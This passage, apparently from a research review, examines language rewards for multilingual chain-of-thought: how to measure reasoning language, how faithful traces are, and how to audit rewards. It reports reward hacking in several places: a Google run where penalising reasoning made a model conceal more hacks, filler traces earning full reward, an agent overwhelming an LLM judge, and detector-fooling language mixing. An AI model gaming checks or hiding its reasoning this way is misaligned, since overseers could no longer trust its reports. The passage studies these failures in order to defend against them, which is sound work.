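They then used MMATH problems to measure how often each layer's text was in the question's language. For the model trained with LANG, the rate stayed high across the layers. They conclude that the model reasons in the question's language throughout, rather than just converting English reasoning at the end.

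The logit lens can detect English in a model's hidden states. When Wendler and colleagues (2024) applied it to Llama 2 models, English words were more probable in the middle layers, before the final layers switched to the language of the prompt. But they found that hidden states in the early layers are far from those of any output word, so text decoded there is weak evidence of how a model reasons. Decoded text can also be fragmentary, which makes its language hard to identify. If Fan and colleagues ran langdetect on it, as they did on finished responses, the program could have deleted some of the English before choosing a label.

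Wang and colleagues used a different method, a score called MEXA, on their Progressive Code-Switching model. Kargaran and colleagues developed MEXA to measure whether a model represents a sentence and its English translation in similar ways. For each layer, the calculation is:

1. Run the model on a set of sentences in both languages and combine the hidden states into one vector per sentence.
2. Calculate the cosine similarity, a measure of how closely two vectors point in the same direction, between every English sentence and every sentence in the other language.
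3. Count a translated pair as aligned if its two sentences are more similar to each other than either is to any other sentence in the opposite language.
4. Divide the number of aligned pairs by the total.

In layers 10 to 25, the model's alignment was about as high as that of a model trained on accuracy alone, which reasons mostly in English. It was also higher than that of a model labelled "SLC-RL", presumably the one trained with the simple language bonus. In the upper layers, its alignment was the lowest of all the models. Wang and colleagues take this to mean that the model keeps English-style reasoning in its middle layers and departs from English only when it puts the result into words.

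Both results could be true of the same model, because MEXA can detect shared meaning in a layer where the logit lens detects only the user's language. Suppose a vector has four numbers, with the first two for meaning and the last two for language. A Thai sentence is (2, 0, 0, 1), its English translation is (2, 0, 1, 0), and an English sentence with another meaning is (0, 2, 1, 0). The Thai sentence has a similarity of 0.8 with its translation and 0 with the other sentence, so MEXA would count it as aligned. Yet the last two numbers completely separate Thai from English, and a logit lens that picked up those numbers would return Thai.

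The difference between the two models may also be real. LANG's hints are worked solutions in the question's language, while Progressive Code-Switching starts from English reasoning, translates it a few lines at a time, and uses a graded reward. Running both methods on both models would help separate the effect of the training from the effect of the measurement.

Wang and colleagues don't say which sentences they compared. MEXA normally uses translated sentences that the model reads, so the score may reflect how the model understands text more than how it solves problems. Neither team changed a hidden state to see whether the answer changed, a test needed to show that the answer depended on that state.

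Even a clear result about the language of the middle layers wouldn't settle whether the trace is faithful. A model could work in a form close to English and still report every step accurately in Thai, or it could use Thai in every layer and make up a justification.

### Swapping traces between languages

A more direct test is to change the written trace and see whether the answer changes. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, using Qwen3 models and distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1 (smaller models trained on its outputs). To set the reasoning language, they put a sentence in that language right after the opening think tag. On a general-knowledge test, this raised the share of Korean sentences in the traces of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen distillation from 15% to 97%.

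They then took the trace for an MGSM problem in one language, attached it to the same problem in another, and had the model answer immediately. Without the swap, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen distillation solved about 88% of the Chinese problems and 28% of the Telugu ones, judging by other figures in the paper. Its Chinese score fell to 40% with Telugu traces, while its Telugu score rose to 87% with Chinese traces.

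The answer therefore depends heavily on the trace. But a finished trace usually contains the answer, so the model may have copied the result without using the steps that led to it.

The languages of the question and the trace also mattered. Given Swahili traces, the model solved 33% of the English problems and 26% of the Swahili ones. When Zhao and colleagues translated Swahili or Telugu traces into English before swapping them, the model usually did better than with the originals. The translation program may have corrected some errors, but a simpler explanation is that the model uses reasoning better when it is written in English. If so, requiring a model to reason in the reader's language can make its traces less useful to the model, even though the reader can follow them more easily.

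Zhao and colleagues also damaged the traces to find out which parts matter. In one test they removed the last third, and in another they changed a number in the last sentence. The table shows some of the results for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen distillation, with losses relative to its accuracy with the full trace.

| Language | Accuracy lost without the last third | Accuracy lost with a wrong last number | Answers that repeated the wrong number |
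|---|---|---|---|
| English | 27% | 16% | 12% |
| German | 35% | 65% | 43% |
| Chinese | 16% | 71% | 59% |
| Thai | 25% | 75% | 61% |
| Swahili | 43% | 73% | 60% |

Zhao and colleagues treat a larger loss as a sign of greater faithfulness, and they conclude that models rely on their traces more in other languages than in English. For this model, support for that conclusion comes mainly from the wrong-number test, because removing the last third of the trace caused about as large a loss in English as in Thai, and a larger one than in Chinese.

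Another interpretation of the wrong-number test is that a model that works through a problem correctly and then repeats a wrong number from the last line is relying on that line and ignoring the earlier steps. In English, the model may have kept the right answer because it followed those steps.

Qwen3-32B behaved very differently. It lost between 72% and 89% of its accuracy, depending on the language, without the last third of its trace, but in every language except Telugu it repeated the wrong number in at most 7% of its answers. Zhao and colleagues suspect it had seen the test problems during training. That would explain why it ignored the wrong number, but a model that had memorised the answers shouldn't need the last third. Perhaps its traces state the answer several times near the end, so altering one copy has little effect.

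The smaller distilled models depended more on the end of the trace, while the larger ones depended more on earlier steps. All these experiments set the language through the prompt, so they can't show how training with a language reward affects faithfulness.

### When a reward depends on the text of the trace

Any reward changes the trace to some extent, because GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. But a reward for the answer alone favours a trace only if it leads to an accepted answer. A language check depends on the words in the trace, so it can give different rewards to two responses with the same answer.

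Rewarding or penalising a model's written reasoning can have side effects. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for reward-hacking shortcuts accidentally applied to that reasoning.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, describes a small training run that was not part of any production model. During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features associated with hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of hacks that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

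If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, then every 100 hacks at the start became 126 by the end. The number the model didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned would have fallen from 89 to 80. Someone who tracked hacking by searching the traces for telltale words would have seen a decrease even though hacking had increased.

In a comparable run without the reasoning in view, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that pressure on the trace caused the decline, although it rests on only two runs. Google cites the result as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

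### Could a language requirement have the same effect?

A language requirement is less likely than Google's penalty to teach a model to conceal things, because it constrains the form of the trace rather than its content. Suppose a model finds a flaw in the answer check and uses it to pass. Under a penalty like Google's, a trace that mentions the flaw gets a lower reward than one that doesn't. Under an all-or-nothing reward, both get 1 if they are in Korean, so training doesn't directly favour leaving the flaw out.

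A language requirement can still indirectly make traces less complete. If a model can express a step only in English, it can pass by leaving the step out or replacing it with a formula. This earns the same reward as a full explanation in Korean and is easier to write. The problem would matter most in the languages the model knows least.

A strict check could also remove useful signs of trouble. Li and colleagues found that QwQ-32B-Preview sometimes switched languages completely when it got stuck. Training against such switches would make the trace look more fluent, even if the model was still stuck. The model could state the difficulty in the required language, but the reward doesn't encourage this.

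A broader concern is that writing thousands of words of reasoning in a prescribed language takes a good deal of control over form, and the model may learn to control content as well. Cheng reports that Gemini models can control their written reasoning better than OpenAI's models on a benchmark called CoTControl, but this comparison doesn't show whether language rewards contribute to that ability.

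Unlike Fan and colleagues' reward, M-Thinker's includes a judge's score for the content of the trace, which makes it closer to Google's penalty. A response gets a higher reward if its trace contains the key results of an English solution, whether or not the model used them to find the answer. A model could learn to add the expected equations to reasoning that didn't depend on them, and the trace would then look sounder but be less faithful.

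Neither Fan and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues tested whether their language rewards made models leave things out. They measured accuracy, the language of the output and the language or alignment of the layers, none of which would reveal an omission. Researchers could test this directly by training two copies of a model on tasks with a known flaw in the answer check, one with the language requirement and one without. If the requirement encourages concealment, the copy trained with it should mention a smaller share of the hacks it uses.

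## How can such a reward be tested before and during training?

Before training a model, a developer can write bad responses and check which ones earn a reward, since the model could learn to produce those. Kirouane and Petrocheilos did this for their Greek model. They also settled on the reward, the training runs and the rules for judging the results before training began, so they couldn't choose a more favourable standard afterwards.

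One team started with a 36-billion-parameter Qwen model that it had already fine-tuned to reason in Greek. The model left out the requested answer line in 24.1% of its responses to Greek questions and leaked the answer into the reasoning trace in 3.5%. When told to reason in English about a Greek question, it did so only 44.8% of the time. The team's reward had five parts, all computed by fixed programs: a correct answer, the right language, the answer line, finishing within the token limit, and following an instruction about which language to reason in.

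### Attacking the reward

Before training, Kirouane and Petrocheilos ran 28 attacks on the reward program, including:

- an answer with no reasoning
- fluent Greek filler that calculated nothing, in a short version and one ten times as long
- several answers at once, or a spray of numbers
- English reasoning inside a code block
- a response cut off in the middle of a number
- pairs of responses in which one obeyed a language instruction and the other didn't

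The attacks exposed three exploits in the draft reward, including one in which a fluent trace without any computation earned full marks. Because filler could meet a minimum length, the researchers instead required the trace to contain an intermediate value (a number that doesn't just restate the answer) before the program rewards behaviour such as using Greek. For the question about the divisors of 196, a trace containing 2² × 7² would meet this requirement, but one that only praised careful thinking and then gave 9 would not.

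The requirement is still easy to meet, because a trace only has to contain a number and the model doesn't have to use it, so filler with an irrelevant number might pass. A developer could add such filler to the list of attacks.

Under an all-or-nothing reward, one check can hide a fault in another. For example, a response with a wrong answer scores 0 even if the language check misses forbidden English in a code block. A test response designed to fool one check should therefore satisfy all the others.

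### Including responses that should pass

In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) automated much of this work with a program that generates altered responses, runs them through a loose checker and a stricter one, and records where the two disagree. The developer inspects the responses that only the loose checker accepts, fixes the fault, and tests again with new variations.

Ray also tried this on Math-Verify, which accepted all 40 correct responses but also 10 of the 60 wrong ones. In those ten, the right number appeared in the text but not as a marked final answer. A stricter program based on SymPy accepted the same 40 and none of the wrong ones. A format check that requires a boxed answer should also reject all ten.

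A test made only of attacks can be misleading, because a checker that rejects everything will pass it. In another of Ray's tests, a program for validating structured data rejected all 80 bad inputs, but only because it couldn't read any of them. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, avoids this problem. Its developers alter correct solutions, keeping some correct and making others wrong, then see whether the checker can tell the difference. For a language check, a developer could make two copies of a good Thai solution, add one English term in brackets to the first, and translate half the lines of the second into English.

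Fixes to a reward also need testing. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) examined tests that language models had written to close loopholes in programming tasks. The known correct solution failed 61.9% of these tests.

Written attacks cover only the faults a developer has thought of, so it also helps to check the model's own outputs. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) sampled 16 programs per task from a model before training and counted those that passed the task's usual tests (about three per task on average) but failed a larger set of about 105. This count predicted well where training later rewarded wrong programs (rank correlation 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement). A similar audit of a language reward would sample responses in each language and have a stricter detector or a native reader check the ones that pass.

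Such an audit can't find exploits that the model learns later. *Gaia2* describes one that was discovered only when the checker was used as a reward. The agent learned to put increasingly complex code into its outputs, which overwhelmed the language model judging them and made it accept wrong results. Adding a check on the style of the output solved the problem.

### Four runs that differ only in the reward

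Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained four copies of their model on the same data, in the same order and with the same random seed. The only difference was the reward:

- **Basic:** a correct answer, the answer line and finishing within the token limit
- **Language:** the basic reward plus one for using the right language
- **Obedience:** an added reward for following instructions about the reasoning language
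- **Random:** a number drawn at random, whatever the response contained

The training set had 2,000 prompts: 800 questions in Greek, the same 800 in English, and 400 prompts with language instructions. With eight responses per prompt, each run produced 16,000 responses and took about 78 GPU-hours.

The researchers stored every response with a separate score for each part of the reward, because a total can hide serious problems. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, for example, about 90% of responses were cut off and scored zero for correctness, so the model improved only at finishing its responses and following the format. The researchers raised the limit to 1,536 tokens.

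In a pilot, the reward program never received the language instructions, so it gave every response 0 for obedience without raising an error. The training program now will not start the obedience run without prompts that contain instructions, and it checks at the end that the instructions reached the reward program.

This kind of fault would look different under an all-or-nothing reward. If a check were stuck at 0, every reward would be 0 and all learning would stop, which is easy to notice. A check stuck at 1 would have no effect, and the pass rate would go up.

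The researchers also decided in advance to stop a run if the model's choice of words became much less varied, if responses more than doubled in length, if the reward rose along with the number of missing answer lines, or if any part of the reward reached its maximum early. None of these happened.

### What a random reward rules out

A model can improve during reinforcement learning for reasons unrelated to what the reward measures. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes a control that assigns each response a reward of 1 or 0 by a fair coin flip. Correct and incorrect responses then have the same chance of a reward, so their average advantage is the same. Rewarding wrong answers would not work as a control because that reward still depends on correctness.

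The control matters because random rewards gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B almost three-quarters of the 29.1-point gain it got from accurate ones. Gupta and Joshi report that Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse with random rewards, and that Qwen's gains largely disappeared on the 2025 AIME. Researchers still disagree about the cause. One possible explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems. Another is that the limit on how far a response's probability can move amplifies habits the model already has. According to *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), training with this limit and random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's output is.

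Kirouane and Petrocheilos therefore decided to withdraw any result that the random run matched. This rule keeps them from crediting the reward for changes that any training would have caused. It doesn't rule out reward hacking, because a model that exploits a flawed check will also do better on that check than one trained with random rewards.

A coin flip is also an imperfect control for a reward that few responses earn. With eight responses per question, 99% of groups would contain both passes and failures under a coin flip, compared with only about 20% under an all-or-nothing reward with a pass rate of 2.7%. Training with the control would therefore produce many more updates. Shuffling the real rewards within each group would keep the number of passes the same but remove their connection to the responses.

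### What changed in the Greek model

The table gives the results on 5,156 Greek questions. The obedience column comes from a separate test with 1,000 Greek questions and an instruction to reason in English.

| Training | Traces in Greek | Missing answer line | Answer leaked into trace | Obeyed instruction | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0% | 24.1% | 3.5% | 44.8% | 73.7% |
| Random | 98.1% | 22.1% | 3.6% | 44.1% | 74.0% |
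| Basic | 98.2% | 2.5% | 0.0% | 48.8% | 77.2% |
| Language | 98.0% | 5.6% | 0.0% | 45.9% | 77.2% |
| Obedience | 98.3% | 2.8% | 0.0% | 53.9% | 77.0% |

Format and leakage easily met their targets of below 10% for missing answer lines and at most 1.5% for leaked answers. The random run stayed close to the starting model on both measures, so extra training alone doesn't explain the improvements.

The rate of missing answer lines can vary a lot between runs. It ranged from 3% to 41% when Kirouane and Petrocheilos repeated an earlier round of supervised training with three random seeds. A drop to 2.5% in a single run would therefore be weak evidence that the reward helped. But all four reinforcement-learning runs started from the same model, and only the three with a meaningful reward improved. Repeating them with other seeds would show how reliable the improvement is.

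The accuracy results are much less certain. The same three supervised runs scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%, a spread of 7.7 points, so the researchers had decided not to count any smaller change as a gain. The three runs with a meaningful reward gained 3.3 to 3.5 points and the random run gained 0.3. This pattern suggests a real improvement, perhaps partly because the scoring program could find more of the answers, but one seed per reward can't establish it. The paper gives a formula for the number of seeds needed to detect a difference Δ with 90% probability at the usual 5% significance level:

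n ≈ 2 × ((1.96 + 1.28) × σ / Δ)²

Here σ is the standard deviation between seeds, which was 4.4 points. For a difference of 3.5 points, n is about 34 seeds per reward. The true number could be very different, because three runs give only a rough estimate of σ, and reinforcement learning from a fixed starting model may vary less than supervised training.

The Greek model kept reasoning in Greek even without a language reward, unlike the Ukrainian model, which switched to English. But the Greek model had already learned to reason in the language of the question, and its training included every question in both languages. A language reward also had little room to improve the model, since 98% of the traces were in Greek at the start. The experiment therefore can't show how well such a reward would work on a model that rarely uses the required language.

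The obedience result shows why it helps to set targets in advance. The researchers had said they would call the behaviour trainable only if compliance rose by at least 15 points and reached 60%. It rose by 9.1 points, which might have looked like a success without that target, and they reported that the behaviour responded to the reward but missed the target. The 9.1-point rise may even overstate the effect of the obedience reward, because compliance also rose by 4.0 points in the basic run, which had no such reward.

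All these runs used one model family and a reward that adds up its parts. Under an all-or-nothing reward, a correct response with no answer line would lose the whole reward, so the model might learn the format faster. It might also learn more slowly if few responses passed every check. The attacks, the random control and the separate logs would work with either kind of reward.

### Why the test needs a different detector

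If a model learns to fool a language detector, a test that uses the same detector will count the fooling as success. LANG, by Fan and colleagues, has this problem. It uses langdetect both to reward the model and to measure its language consistency, and its joint score depends on that measurement.

Suppose a model writes 60 of 100 responses entirely in Thai and mixes languages in the other 40. If the detector wrongly accepts 5% of the mixed responses, measured consistency is 62%. If the model then learns a way of mixing that the detector accepts 95% of the time, measured consistency rises to 98%, although the model still writes only 60 responses entirely in Thai.

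LANG's results don't show that this happened, but the scores would look much the same if it had, and M-Thinker's mixed Thai responses show that the risk is real. The problem could also distort comparisons with models trained on accuracy and format rewards alone, because only a language reward favors responses that fool langdetect. Fan and colleagues could check for this without more training by running a different detector on saved responses.

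Wang and colleagues raised the cut-off, which can expose some language mixing but still relies on langdetect's labels. Their separate check with DeepSeek-V3 is therefore more independent evidence.

Using the same program for training and testing does less harm when the program measures the goal directly. Kirouane and Petrocheilos rewarded the requested answer line and then counted how often it was missing, which is reasonable because they wanted the line itself. A language detector's label, by contrast, is only a substitute for what a reader wants from a Thai explanation.

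In Zhang's MBPP experiment, mentioned earlier, weak tests inflated the training reward without affecting accuracy on new problems. Zhang scored every model on new tasks with the larger set of tests. This should, if anything, have favoured the models trained with that set, but they scored only 0.2 points higher.

### A procedure for a language reward

A developer using an all-or-nothing reward could test it during training as follows:

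1. **Log each check separately for every language.** Fan and colleagues plot only the share of responses that pass everything, which can stay the same while the model changes a great deal. If 30% of responses are correct and 67% are in Thai, about 20% will be both, assuming the two are independent. The result is the same if 60% are correct and 33% are in Thai. A program that stops at the first failed check won't record the others, so it should run all three on at least a random sample.

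2. **Read a sample of passes in each language.** Native readers should look for mixed languages, missing explanations and answers that don't follow from the reasoning. The sample needs to be reasonably large. If readers find no mixing in 20 responses, as M-Thinker's reviewers did for several languages, the true rate could still be as high as 14%. With 50 responses, the limit falls to about 6%. Both figures are 95% upper bounds.

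3. **Read the near misses.** These are responses that fail exactly one check, and they are a good place to find false rejections. A Greek speaker reading responses that failed only the answer check could have noticed that the program misread Greek number formats. Comparing languages also helps, because a check that fails many good responses in one language and few in another probably has a fault specific to that language.

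4. **Run a second detector that doesn't affect the reward.** It should work differently from the first, for example by counting letters in each script. Growing disagreement between the two during training may mean that the model is learning to exploit the first one. Before relying on the second detector, the developer should test it on responses that people have already labelled as mixed or unmixed. If it later becomes part of the reward, the developer will need another one for testing.

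5. **Repeat the checks as the model changes.** Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring false acceptances and false rejections on the model's own responses at the start and end of training. They cite a checker that rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one. That checker had no stored answers to compare against, so an ordinary answer check may be more stable, but a language detector has no stored answer either.

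6. **Test the starting model again alongside the trained one.** When Kirouane and Petrocheilos did this, only 1.1% of the starting model's responses seemed to lack an answer line, instead of the 24% they had measured before. A default setting had turned off the reasoning trace, and the software had spent four hours on four GPUs testing the wrong mode without reporting an error. They discarded the results and ran the tests again with reasoning turned on.
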